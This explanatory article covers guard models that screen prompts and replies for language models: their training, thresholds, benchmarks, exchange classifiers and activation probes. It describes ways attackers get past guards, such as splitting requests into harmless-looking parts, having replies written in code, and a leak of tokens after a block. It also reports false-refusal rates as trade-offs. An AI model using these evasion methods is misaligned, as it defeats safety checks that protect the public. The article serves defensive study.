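# Guard models that stand between users and language models: how they work, how they are tested, and what game theory says about them

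## What a guard model is and where it sits

A guard model is an AI system that reads the messages between a user and a language model and can stop, reroute or change anything it scores as harmful. The language model it protects is called the target model. The terms guardrail, safeguard model, safety classifier and moderation filter mean roughly the same thing as guard model. A guard is usually smaller than its target model and produces a score or label rather than a conversational reply. Anthropic and OpenAI run guards on their most capable models, mainly to keep users from getting help with biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks.

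A developer can also train the target model itself to refuse dangerous requests. This training changes the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behavior, while a guard works from outside and leaves them unchanged. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) count this as a distinct advantage of guards, because it preserves the target model's abilities. Their paper, *SoK*, surveys guards against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to obtain answers that the safeguards should prevent.

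### The path of a request

A student might ask a chatbot to explain some high-school chemistry, while someone else asks the same chatbot how to purify a restricted chemical for a weapon. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, lists the first topic among its examples of permitted content and the second among its examples of restricted content.

An input guard scores each message before the target model reads it. The student's question gets a low score and goes through, but the other request gets a high score and the system blocks it. The target model uses no computation on the blocked request, and the person sees a refusal or, on some of Anthropic's models, an answer from a less capable model. The guard often reads more than the user's message. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the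 checks on Claude Fable 5.2 also cover stored memory, files and web search results, so text that the user didn't write can trigger a block.

Suppose the second person tries again and words the request so innocently that the input guard scores it as harmless. The target model may still refuse, because its developer trained it to. If it starts to answer, a guard can stop the answer before it is finished. Language models write in tokens, each a word or a piece of one. Sharma and colleagues built an output guard that estimates at every token how likely the full reply is to be harmful. Once the estimate passes a set level, called the threshold, the system cuts the reply off.

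OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, describes a different approach for higher-risk uses. Classifiers monitor the target model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing each token. When the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the text on the user's screen. A separate check then examines the content, and the system either blocks the reply or lets it continue.

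Stopping a reply halfway takes sound engineering as well as an accurate guard. During a bug-bounty test of Anthropic's guards, an implementation error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output guard had flagged a reply. Sharma and colleagues investigated one report that seemed to show a general method of defeating the guards and found that it relied on these extra tokens.

A guard can also check the complete reply before the user sees any of it. This gives the guard the most information, but the delay matters in chat and coding products, where people expect text to appear immediately.

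The student should notice only a slight delay. But a harmless request can fail at any of these points. A question about which household cleaners react dangerously may get a high risk score before it reaches the model, or the wording of a correct answer may start to resemble a recipe.

### Why a target model that already refuses gets a guard

Trained refusals have become much harder to get around. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests on the company's own set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still failed to refuse about one request in twelve. An older Claude model with no guards refused only 14% of the jailbreaks for chemical-weapons information that Sharma and colleagues tried. With an input guard and an output guard, the system refused over 95%. The guards raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by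 0.38 percentage points and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. Sharma and colleagues had kept these jailbreaks out of the guards' training data, so memorisation alone doesn't explain the result, but nobody had tailored the attacks to these particular guards.

Developers can also change a guard without retraining the target model, which avoids the risk of shifting the model's behaviour on unrelated tasks. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and within days the US government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past its cybersecurity safeguards. By June 30, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had trained a new guard that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding and debugging work. In August, Anthropic loosened its biology guard by rewriting the rules and retraining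 it. In the company's own tests, this cut the number of biology-related requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

The separation also lets a company offer the same model commercially with different safeguards. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations doing security or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

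A guard also has only one task, sorting text, whereas a target model has to assess a request and satisfy it at the same time, in a conversation that the user largely steers. A small model can learn to sort text, and Sharma and colleagues note that specialising a model for classification can considerably reduce the computation it needs.

The last reason to add a guard is that an attacker must then defeat both the guard and the target model. Wang and colleagues count a jailbreak as successful only if the guard allows the exchange and the target model produces something harmful. The guard adds less protection if the same disguise works on both, and they may well share blind spots if they learned from the same examples. OpenAI trains its model's refusals on biological misuse separately from its classifiers, with the stated aim of making their failures less correlated.

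### The pipeline as a formula

McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026), in *STACK*, put the arrangement into a short definition. Call the user's prompt q. The target model m is a function that takes a string of text and returns another, so its reply to the prompt is m(q). An input guard f_q gives the prompt a score between 0 and 1, and an output guard f_r does the same for the reply. Each has a threshold, t_q and t_r. The pipeline p wraps around the target model and turns it into a new system, p(m), which behaves as follows:

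p(m)(q) = m(q) if f_q(q) < t_q and f_r(m(q)) < t_r; otherwise p(m)(q) is the empty string.

The user gets the target model's unaltered reply only if both scores are below their thresholds. The following example uses invented numbers, with both thresholds at 0.5.

| Request | Input score | Output score | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student's question | 0.03 | 0.02 | The reply |
| The weapons request, asked openly | 0.94 | Irrelevant | Nothing |
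| The weapons request in disguise | 0.31 | 0.88 | Nothing |
| The same, with the reply disguised too | 0.31 | 0.40 | Harmful text |

The "and" in the definition means that each guard can block a reply on its own, so for any given prompt an additional guard can only shrink the set of replies that reach the user. It may catch harm that the others missed, but it cannot undo their false alarms.

Real systems differ from the formula in a few ways, most of which it can accommodate. A guard that scores an exchange (the prompt and reply together) adds another condition of the same form. A system that reroutes requests returns a weaker model's answer instead of the empty string. A streaming guard applies the output test repeatedly to the partial reply as it grows.

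The definition must also cover what counts as a successful attack. An attacker starts with a harmful question and may rewrite it in any way. McKenzie and colleagues score the harmfulness of the answer against the original question, not the rewritten one. An attack therefore fails if it gets past the guards but disguises the question so thoroughly that the target model answers a different, innocent one. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which the attacker obtains a harmful answer.

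### Missed harm and false refusals

A guard can err by letting harmful material through (a false negative, or missed harm) or by stopping harmless material (a false positive, or false refusal). Lowering a given guard's threshold for blocking reduces missed harm but increases false refusals.

Anthropic deliberately sets its guards to fire on some requests that it knows are probably harmless, a band it calls a safety margin. With this margin, a jailbreak that gets only slightly past a guard reaches requests that were probably harmless anyway. Legitimate users whose requests fall within the margin are worse off. Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5's cybersecurity guards much larger than in any earlier release.

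SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, measured both kinds of error in tests that OpenAI reports. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66.2% of the requests it should have refused and allowed 99% of harmless ones. GPT-6 Astra, with its safeguards on, refused 82.9% and allowed 95.3%. Missed refusals fell from about 34% to 17%, while false refusals rose from 1% to nearly 5%. The target model and its safeguards both changed between the two releases, so it is unclear how much of the shift came from the guards.

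Even small refusal rates matter because nearly all traffic is harmless. The extra 0.38 percentage points reported by Sharma and colleagues adds 3,800 refusals per million ordinary requests. Published rates also use different denominators. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Fable 5's safeguards fired in fewer than 5% of sessions on average at launch, but a session can hold many requests and some of those blocks were correct. McKenzie and colleagues adjusted every pipeline in their experiments to refuse 15% of a set of harmless queries, a rate they call impractically high for most products and one that favours the defender.

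A guard's miss does not always lead to a harmful answer. Wang and colleagues separately measure the share of jailbreak attempts that the guard passes as safe and the share that also yield a harmful reply. The difference between the two is the share that got past the guard but failed on the target model.

### What an attacker knows and can change

How often a guard misses an attack depends on the attacker. A static test uses attacks fixed in advance, without regard to the guard under test. An adaptive attacker uses what it knows or learns about the guard to change the attack. OpenAI ran both kinds of test on GPT-6 Astra, with its guards switched off to measure the model alone. The static test was a fixed set of prompts from attacker models, half of them from an attacker that had not helped generate the training data. In the adaptive test, attackers read the model's answers and adjusted over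 several turns, and the model passed only if it withstood every attempt in the attacker's budget.

A guard can pass one test and fail another. McKenzie and colleagues tested the best pipeline they built on a set of clearly harmful requests. Attacks from a fixed repertoire succeeded on none of them, but an attack that adapted to the pipeline succeeded on 71%.

Attackers need information to adapt, and they differ in how much they can get. With white-box access, an attacker has the guard's weights and can compute exactly how each change of wording moves the score. Anyone has this access to a guard whose weights are public. With black-box access, an attacker can only send queries and see the responses. If the attacker can tell whether the input guard or the output guard blocked a query, they can work on one guard at a time. When McKenzie and colleagues wrote, attackers could tell this from the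 public interface to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. An attacker with no useful access to a pipeline can still develop an attack on a similar public one and hope that it carries over.

Developers give their own testers more information than outsiders get. The private firms that tested GPT-6 Astra's safeguards could see which stage had blocked them, and OpenAI let internal testers read the model's reasoning and the safeguards' written policies. If testers with this information can't find a jailbreak, that is better evidence that the safeguards work than if outsiders can't find one.

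Some of these words have other meanings in the technical literature. Wang and colleagues call a guard "static" if it analyses a prompt without altering it, and "black-box" if it doesn't need access to the target model's internals.

### From moderation filters to today's guards

Early guard models include OpenAI's Moderation API, from 2022, and Llama Guard, from 2023. The Moderation API offered developers a text classifier for unsafe content, which OpenAI built by fine-tuning, or further training an existing model on labelled examples. Llama Guard was itself a language model and could check both prompts and replies for a range of risks. Some early filters ignored meaning and measured only how improbable a prompt's wording was. Wang and colleagues point out that this worked only against attacks that relied on strings of gibberish.

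Constitutional Classifiers, which Anthropic presented in January 2025, had the narrower aim of stopping universal jailbreaks, methods that work on most harmful questions in a domain. Sharma and colleagues focused on these because making a weapon takes many correct answers, and a novice cannot tell which answers are wrong. They trained a pair of guards from a written list of permitted and restricted topics. Later in 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI were both using layered defences of this general type around their leading models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.

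Some current guard systems can send a request to a different model instead of blocking it. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, runs classifiers on every request. Requests about offensive cybersecurity, much of biology and a few tasks in AI development go to one of the company's less capable Opus models, and the user sees a notice of the switch. According to Anthropic, no model answers requests that try to extract Fable's hidden reasoning.

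OpenAI describes a cascade for GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September 2026. In a cascade, a guard that needs little compute reads everything and passes suspicious cases to one that needs more. Here, a fast classifier first checks whether a conversation touches on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a language model trained to reason about the company's safety rules determines which category of risk the reply falls into, if any, and blocks the reply if the risk is high. OpenAI also runs a separate monitor that checks whether the target model goes beyond what its user asked for while carrying out a task.

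## How a guard model is trained

The developer of a guard starts with a written policy on what to block and what to allow, then trains a model to score text by that policy. Sharma and colleagues describe the steps in detail for Constitutional Classifiers, for which language models generated the training examples from the written rules.

### Writing the rules

Sharma and colleagues call the list a constitution. Their version for chemical weapons restricts conversations about acquiring, producing, formulating or delivering the most tightly controlled chemicals, and about getting around export controls and suppliers' checks.

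The list of permitted content is much longer. It includes everyday chemistry, such as how soap works, and ordinary subjects from gardening to game theory. It also includes harmful subjects outside chemistry, such as phishing, because this guard is meant to catch only one kind of harm. Some permitted entries, such as purifying natural gas or getting access to a college laboratory, share vocabulary with the restricted ones. Training on such examples should make the guard less likely to flag text just because it contains the word "purify".

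Adding examples based on the permitted list improved the guards' robustness to jailbreaks by over 40%, even though both versions also trained on a general pool of harmless text. Harmless examples probably help a guard catch harm because of how the threshold is set. If the guard gives high scores to ordinary chemistry questions, the developer has to raise the threshold to limit false refusals, and more harmful requests then score below it.

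### Turning the rules into examples

Sharma and colleagues used a "helpful-only" model, one trained to assist but not to avoid harm, because an ordinary chat model would refuse to write much of the restricted material. The helpful-only model wrote queries for the categories in the constitution, then harmful and harmless replies to each query. Another language model removed any refusals, since a refusal labelled as a harmful reply would train the guard to treat refusals as harmful.

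Real attackers usually disguise their requests, so the researchers prepared the guards by making altered copies of the examples. They translated and paraphrased the text, varied the system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to the target model), applied known jailbreak styles and combined several of these changes. Each copy kept its label because its meaning stayed the same. Robustness generally improved with the number of alterations, the amount of training data and the size of the guard model.

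For an early prototype, the team also had a model invent new attacks from descriptions of known ones. They dropped this step for the later chemical-weapons guards because examples meant to be harmless were too close to the restricted categories, which made the labels unreliable. Other developers train a guard against an attacker that learns in response.

The last ingredient was the general pool of harmless prompts and replies, which came from outside contractors rather than from users' conversations.

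### Fitting the two guards

Both chemical-weapons guards started as a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, that had been trained to predict text but not to act as a chat assistant. They protected the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Versions of Haiku with chat training made worse guards, probably because that training had already taught them a different standard of harm. For example, a chat model may have learned to treat every discussion of explosives as harmful, while this constitution covers only chemical weapons.

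The input guard reads the conversation inside a template, which adds instructions and ends partway through a statement about whether the dialogue was harmful. The guard then predicts how the statement continues. It was also trained to flag any attempt to set up a cipher or private code, whatever the content, because an output guard that sees only the reply could not understand a reply written in code.

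The output guard's token-by-token estimates come from an extra layer, called a value head, which produces numbers between 0 and 1. Training pushes these numbers towards the label of the complete reply, y, which is 1 if the reply is harmful and 0 if it is not. For a reply of T tokens, the quantity that training minimises is:

L = λ · L_NTP + BCE(y, p₁) + BCE(y, p₂) + … + BCE(y, p_T)

Here p_k is the guard's estimate after k tokens. BCE is binary cross-entropy, a penalty that is small when the estimate is close to the label and large when the guard is confidently wrong. L_NTP, the usual penalty for mispredicting the next token, helps prevent overfitting, and λ sets its weight.

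Sharma and colleagues changed the definition of p_k during training. At first it was simply the value head's reading at token k, written s_k. Gradually it became the highest reading so far:

p_k = (1 − ω) · s_k + ω · max(s₁, …, s_k)

The weight ω rose from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training. Suppose the first three readings are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. The estimate after the third token is 0.2 at the start of training, 0.45 when ω is one half, and 0.7 at the end. The maximum matches how the guard works in use, because if the system cuts off a reply at the second token, a low reading at the third cannot restore it. But training on the maximum from the start can be unstable, because only the highest-scoring token provides a learning signal.

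In the researchers' tests, a value head was less accurate than sentence completion, but they used it for the output guard because it made streaming simpler. To check whether the guard stopped replies early enough, they took 10,000 replies to jailbreaks and cut each one where the guard would have stopped it. In 1.17% of these replies, the text before the cut already contained harmful information.

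### Setting the thresholds

After training the guards, Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of input and output thresholds and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false refusals. On multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, the guards could add at most half a percentage point to the false refusal rate. The limit was 5% for single questions from WildChat and for a benchmark designed to provoke unnecessary refusals.

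The prototype, which was built without such limits and put robustness first, refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai. Guards built with the improved method for the same constitution had a false refusal rate of about 1.74%. The thresholds account for only part of this improvement, which also came from more training data and a longer list of permitted content.

A guard that wrongly flags few questions on average can still flag many from specialists. The chemical-weapons guards wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, but 26% of those in GPQA, which contains much harder scientific questions. Larger guards generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness, which suggests that the small ones had learned too little chemistry to distinguish difficult questions from dangerous ones.

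When the policy changes, the developer edits the constitution, generates new examples, retrains the guards and sets the thresholds again. Nobody has to label thousands of examples by hand, but every change still requires a training run.

### Guards with a fixed list of harms

Most open guards, which anyone can download and run, are trained to detect a general list of harms that their developer chose. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) puts Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard in this group. The list for one of NVIDIA's guards has 23 categories, including violence, malware, profanity and copyright.

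A guard model's answers are short, so they are quick to produce. Llama Guard writes whether the content is safe and then names any hazard categories, according to *RePolicy* (2026), a paper on guards for AI agents. Qwen3Guard also has a middle label, "controversial", which a system must treat as either safe or unsafe.

This kind of guard takes a lot of work to update. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that the company made its Moderation API classifiers by curating thousands of safe and unsafe examples by hand. The classifier learns the policy only from the labels on these examples, so if the policy changes, the developer has to collect or relabel examples and retrain the classifier. A company that only wants to use an open guard is largely limited to the harms its maker had in mind. A gaming forum that wants to catch posts about cheating, for example, will probably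 find no suitable category.

### A general model with a few examples

A developer can skip training and use few-shot prompting, which means giving a general language model instructions and some labelled examples in its prompt. To change the policy, the developer edits the prompt and checks the threshold again. Running the guard takes more compute because the prompt is longer, although a system can store the fixed part and reuse it. Sharma and colleagues found that more examples generally made a prompted guard better, but each one lengthened the prompt, and the method did not readily support streaming.

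McKenzie and colleagues compared few-shot guards with specialised ones, using each to check both the prompts to and the replies from the same target model, Qwen3-14B. Every pipeline refused 15% of harmless queries, so no guard could look better simply by blocking more of everything. They then ran three published attacks, none adapted to the guards, on two sets of harmful requests. StrongREJECT covers a wide range of harms, while ClearHarm contains only requests with no plausible innocent use.

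Among the specialised guards, ShieldGemma did best against the most effective attack, which rewrites requests persuasively, and was competitive against the other two. But a few-shot version of Gemma 2 beat it in every test. Both guards come from the same 9-billion-parameter model. Google fine-tuned it to make ShieldGemma, while McKenzie and colleagues only gave it a few examples in the prompt. On ClearHarm, none of the three attacks succeeded against the few-shot Gemma 2. Most of the specialised guards did worse on ClearHarm than on StrongREJECT, even though ClearHarm's requests are more obviously harmful.

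Sharma and colleagues, by contrast, found that their fine-tuned guards, based on the small Haiku model, were more robust than the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 32 examples in its prompt, and caused fewer false refusals. A likely reason is that their guards had trained on examples of the exact harm being tested, disguised in many ways, while ShieldGemma had trained on a few broad categories. ShieldGemma may also have been at a disadvantage when judging replies, because McKenzie and colleagues left the user's prompt blank for guards designed to see both the prompt and the reply. Together, the two results suggest that fine-tuning helps when the training data closely match the harm, and that otherwise a ready-made guard may do worse than a well-prompted general model.

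### Guards that read the policy

In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, an open guard in two sizes. It receives a written policy and the content to judge, reasons about how the policy applies and gives a verdict. It is based on an approach that OpenAI first developed for an internal guard called Safety Reasoner. OpenAI trained that guard by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when its judgements matched those of human experts. It learns to apply a policy, so the policy can change later.

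Developers can update a guard like gpt-oss-safeguard by editing its written policy, without training it again. In March 2026, OpenAI published ready-made policies for protecting teenagers, which developers can give to the model as prompts (*Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens*, 2026).

The guard uses time and computation each time it runs, because it has to read the policy and reason about it. In some of OpenAI's launches, safety reasoning took up to 16% of all computation. The company limits these demands with a cascade, and sometimes by letting the review run while the user reads the reply.

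Accuracy is also limited. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes a test in which the guard had to apply several policies at once and scored a point only if it got all of them right. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard managed this for 46.3% of texts, and Safety Reasoner for 52.2%. The general model that gpt-oss-safeguard was made from managed 32.5%, so the extra training helped considerably. OpenAI also reports that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard, which fits the explanation that fine-tuning is worthwhile when matching data are available.

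Guard models make more mistakes with longer policies, especially when one rule changes the effect of another. Zhang and colleagues gave models a conversation and a policy and asked for every rule that the conversation violated. With about 16 independent rules, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard named exactly the right set in 38.6% of cases. When the researchers added exceptions and conditions, its score fell to 2%, while that of the general model GPT-5.5 fell from 54% to 35.3%. The guard's score on these harder cases rose to 42.3% when the researchers organised the relevant text for it and asked about one rule at a time. It could apply most rules separately but failed to work out how the rules in a long list affected one another. But checking each rule separately takes many more calls to the guard. The test is also stricter than most products need, since a guard that spots five violations out of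 six would still block the conversation.

Work in 2026 has tried to make policy-reading guards more reliable and reduce the computation they need. *ConsisGuard* gives a teacher model the policy, a text and the correct verdict, and has it explain how the policy leads to that verdict. It then trains the guard only on explanations that follow from the policy and justify the verdict. *LPG* proposes doing most of the reasoning in the model's internal states instead of writing it out. *Jev-Guard* arranges policies in an editable tree and first selects the one that applies, so the guard doesn't have to read them all. It reports 93.7% accuracy on 7,033 cases, with an average of 240 milliseconds to choose a policy and classify the text.

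### How open guards compare

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten open guards on 1,445 prompts. Most came from public collections of jailbreaks, harmful requests and ordinary conversations. Young wrote 145 of them, mostly harmful requests in a plausible professional setting. The table gives the results for nine of the guards.

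| Guard | Developer | Harmless prompts allowed | Harmful prompts caught | Accuracy on Young's own prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Alibaba | 91.2% | 82.0% | 33.8% |
| WildGuard 7B | Allen AI | 91.8% | 78.0% | 41.5% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | IBM | 88.0% | 77.1% | 46.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | Meta | 64.1% | 57.6% | 51.0% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | IBM | 65.7% | 49.9% | 49.7% |
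| ShieldGemma 2B | Google | 94.3% | 44.9% | 27.6% |
| Nemotron Safety 8B | NVIDIA | 89.8% | 44.8% | 24.1% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | Google | 95.9% | 32.2% | 29.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Meta | 97.3% | 21.8% | 24.8% |

Some of the guards' answers could not be read as a verdict, so a guard could fail to allow a harmless prompt without refusing it. Granite Guardian 3.2 did not allow 34.3% of harmless prompts but refused only 25.7%. It and the Nemotron guard sometimes answered the user's request, harmful or not, instead of classifying it.

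ShieldGemma 9B looks much weaker here than in the comparison by McKenzie and colleagues, perhaps partly because Young tested each guard at its default settings, where ShieldGemma blocks very little. McKenzie and colleagues made it stricter until its pipeline refused as many harmless queries as the other pipelines. Llama Guard's low scores may be partly because Young counted every prompt from the jailbreak collections as one to refuse. A guard trained on a list of hazards may well pass a role-play prompt that mentions none of them.

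Qwen3Guard's accuracy fell from 91% on the public prompts to 33.8% on Young's own. Young suspects that some guards were trained on the public prompts, but says the results can't prove it. Some of the new labels are also debatable. One example of a hard-to-detect attack is a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering.

A more recent comparison, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, includes newer guards such as Llama Guard 4 and gpt-oss-safeguard. The benchmarking firm partnered on it with NVIDIA, which sells guards and had several in the test, though the firm describes its analysis as independent. It ran the guards on 7,232 prompts from three public datasets, one of which includes 250 safe questions with alarming wording. Some guards caught more harmful prompts but blocked more harmless ones, and the firm concluded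 that no single guard is best for every product. The datasets date from 2023 or 2024, so developers could have trained their guards on them.

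## What the guard reads: prompts, replies, whole exchanges and internal activations

In the benchmarks by Young and Artificial Analysis, each guard read only the user's prompt. A guard can also read the reply, the whole exchange or the target model's internal activations. Even a well-trained guard will miss harm that doesn't show in the material it receives.

### The prompt alone

An input guard acts before the target model starts writing, so when it correctly blocks a prompt, the model produces no harmful text. It also reads any instructions about how to answer, such as a request for a reply in code.

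Sharma and colleagues measured how much each guard contributed, using a random tenth of the prompts from their bug-bounty test. A Claude model with refusal training but no guards gave harmful answers to about 14% of them. An input guard reduced this to 2%, and adding an output guard reduced it to 0.5%. The 14% figure is probably so low because participants often reworded the questions so much that the meaning changed.

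The input guard has to classify a request without access to the target model's reply. A vague chemistry question may produce a textbook paragraph or a detailed procedure. An attacker can also scatter the pieces of a harmful request across a long text and leave the target model to reassemble them.

### The reply as it streams out

An output guard reads the model's reply before the user receives it. However strangely an attacker words the prompt, the reply must contain the harmful information in some form to be useful to the attacker.

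*FreoStream* (2026) defines a streaming guard as a function that runs after every new token. It takes the user's prompt, the reply so far and the new token, and returns a verdict (safe or unsafe) and an action (continue or block). The first "unsafe" verdict ends the reply. The difficulty is that the guard must reach each verdict without seeing the rest of the reply. A reply that begins "Dissolve the powder in warm water" could turn into a cleaning tip or harmful instructions.

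One remedy is to judge larger pieces of text. *SentGuard* (2026) checks each sentence as soon as it is complete, while the target model keeps writing, and releases only sentences that pass. The paper argues that token-by-token checks require many runs of the guard, and that fragments carry too little meaning, which makes the verdicts unstable and causes false alarms.

A guard can also forecast whether a partial reply will become harmful. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) trains a guard to estimate how harmful the likely continuations are, so it can step in before an explicit violation. This guard stepped in on time more often and missed fewer unsafe replies than a comparable guard trained to find the point where harm begins. Annotators also don't have to mark that point in every training example. The output guard that Sharma and colleagues built forecasts too. A guard that forecasts may, however,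 stop a reply that would have stayed harmless.

Neither remedy helps if the reply only makes sense alongside the prompt. For example, if the prompt gives ordinary words a hidden meaning, a guard that reads only the reply will miss it.

### Where separate guards left gaps

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe the successor to Anthropic's original guards in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They first attacked the original input and output guards and found two general weaknesses. An attacker could split a harmful request into parts that each looked harmless, so the input guard missed it. An attacker could also get the target model to disguise its reply, sometimes so that nobody could interpret it without the prompt. Both guards' scores then stay below their thresholds, although the conversation as a whole contains enough to recognise the harm.

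These disguises make the target model's answers worse, so an attacker who gets past the guards this way receives less reliable help. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4 the hard science questions of GPQA Diamond, once normally and once through each of two such attacks. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and 49% with the other. But Cunningham, Wei and colleagues expect that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less.

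### Reading the exchange as a whole

Their solution was an exchange classifier, a guard that reads the reply together with its prompt. It first scores the prompt alone, as an input guard does, then scores the conversation again after each new batch of tokens the target model writes. The system stores the guard's earlier computations so that the guard doesn't have to reprocess the prompt each time.

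A classifier that reads the whole exchange can more easily spot a word substitution that looks innocent in the reply, because it also reads the prompt that set it up. It also helps with requests scattered in pieces, because the target model often reassembles them as it answers. The reassembled text tends to resemble the ciphers that Anthropic's input guards are trained to flag.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues turned their input guard, based on Claude 3.5 Haiku, into an exchange classifier by letting it read replies as well as prompts. It needed no special training, and it replaced the separate output guard. They set the old and new systems to each refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations and paid people to attack both. The attackers found about half as many serious weaknesses per query in the exchange classifier. It also refused less production traffic, 0.038% compared with 0.073% for the old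 system.

Some of the improvement may have come from the size of the guard. In the older system, a model smaller than Haiku read the replies, so the new system changed both the context and the guard model. This is also why it needed about 50% more computation. The two systems also protected different Claude models. The researchers doubt this mattered much, because earlier tests showed that robustness depends mainly on the guards.

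Reading both sides of a conversation won't help an exchange classifier if the exchange is disguised in a code that the target model can follow but the smaller classifier cannot. The classifier also cannot connect questions that a user asks in separate conversations.

### Reading the target model's activations

The target model usually has to interpret a disguised request correctly to answer it. Its activations may therefore contain information that a separate guard would have to recover from the text. A linear probe is a very simple classifier that looks for this information in the activations.

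A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for every token. The probe built by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues joins the lists from all layers into one long list, a_t, for the token at position t. It multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and adds a constant, b:

z_t = w · a_t + b

It then turns this raw score into a number between 0 and 1:

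p_t = σ(z_t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z_t))

A raw score of 0 gives 0.5, a score of 4 gives about 0.98, and a score of −4 gives about 0.02. Training adjusts only the weights w and the constant b, leaving the target model unchanged. The activations at each token also depend on all the text before it, so a probe that runs during the reply takes the prompt into account too.

A probe needs very little computation because the target model has already produced the activations. If the target model has 46 layers with 4,096 activations each, the probe does one multiplication and one addition per activation, or about 377,000 operations per token (2 × 46 × 4,096). A separate guard with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many. In an earlier 2025 study, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found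 that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the target model's size.

### Averaging the scores

A probe that acts on every token separately is easily misled. One odd token can produce a high score in a harmless reply, and a single high score is enough to stop the text. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues therefore trained their probe on the average raw score of the latest 16 tokens:

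z̄_t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−15)) / 16

Suppose 15 tokens score −4 and one scores 8. The high-scoring token alone would give a probability of harm above 0.999, but the average score of −3.25 gives about 0.04. If the text really is harmful, many neighbouring tokens should also score high, which raises the average.

In the researchers' tests, windows of around 16 tokens worked best, and much shorter or much longer ones let more attacks through. In live use, the probe replaces the window with a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, so that the system stores only one number between tokens.

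### Why a harmless opening should not count as harmful

Each training example has one label for the entire exchange, but the probe must score every token. Suppose two conversations begin with the same harmless paragraph about laboratory equipment. One continues with safety advice and is labeled 0, while the other explains how to make a weapon and is labeled 1. If training gives every token equal weight, the second conversation pushes the scores for the shared paragraph up and the first pushes them down. With equal numbers of each kind, the probe learns to score the paragraph at 0.5.

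Cunningham, Wei and colleagues avoid this with a softmax-weighted loss. The quantity that training minimises is a weighted sum over the token positions, starting at the sixteenth:

L = Σ w_t · BCE(y, σ(z̄_t)), where w_t = e^(z̄_t/τ) / Σ e^(z̄_s/τ)

Here y is the label of the exchange, and BCE is the penalty for wrong estimates that was also used to train the output guard. The weights w_t, which are separate from the probe's own weights w, add up to 1 over the exchange and are largest where the probe's averaged score is highest. The temperature τ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on those positions, and the researchers set it to 1.

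Suppose the averaged score is −5 during the harmless opening and 3 once the weapon instructions begin. Each position in the opening then has about one three-thousandth the weight of a position in the instructions. Even though the exchange carries the label 1, the probe can score the opening as harmless with almost no penalty, as long as it gives a high score somewhere in the exchange.

In a harmless exchange, the same weights make the penalty for even a single high score large, because a point where the score jumps to 3 gets most of the weight. This suits how the system is used, since one false alarm ends a reply. Weighting positions by the probe's confidence in either direction would not work, because it would again penalise confident "harmless" scores in the opening.

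Averaging and the weighted loss each reduced the number of attacks the probe let through, and using both reduced it further. The combination also beat the method Sharma and colleagues had used for their output guard, which gradually moves from the current score to the highest score so far.

### Results on recorded attacks

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None of these people's exchanges were in the training data. The probe read Claude Sonnet 4's activations, and its threshold allowed it to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations.

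When the probe read all layers, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. Probes that read fewer layers did worse. The full probe did better than the smaller of two external guards and almost as well as the larger, which was based on Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The 1.4% figure may be slightly too low, because the test counted an attack as stopped if the guard flagged it at any point, even after some harmful text had come out.

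The best combination averaged the raw scores of the probe and the larger external guard. It let through far fewer attacks than either alone, while combining the two external guards helped only modestly. To find out why, the researchers compared how each guard ranked the attacks from least to most suspicious. The two external guards' rankings were more similar to each other than the probe's was to the larger guard's. All three were trained on the same exchanges, so the difference probably comes from what they read. The researchers chose the exact weights using the test data, which makes the combinations look slightly better than they are, but equal weights did nearly as well.

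All of these attacks were recordings, so none of the attackers could respond to the probe.

### Long prompts and long sessions

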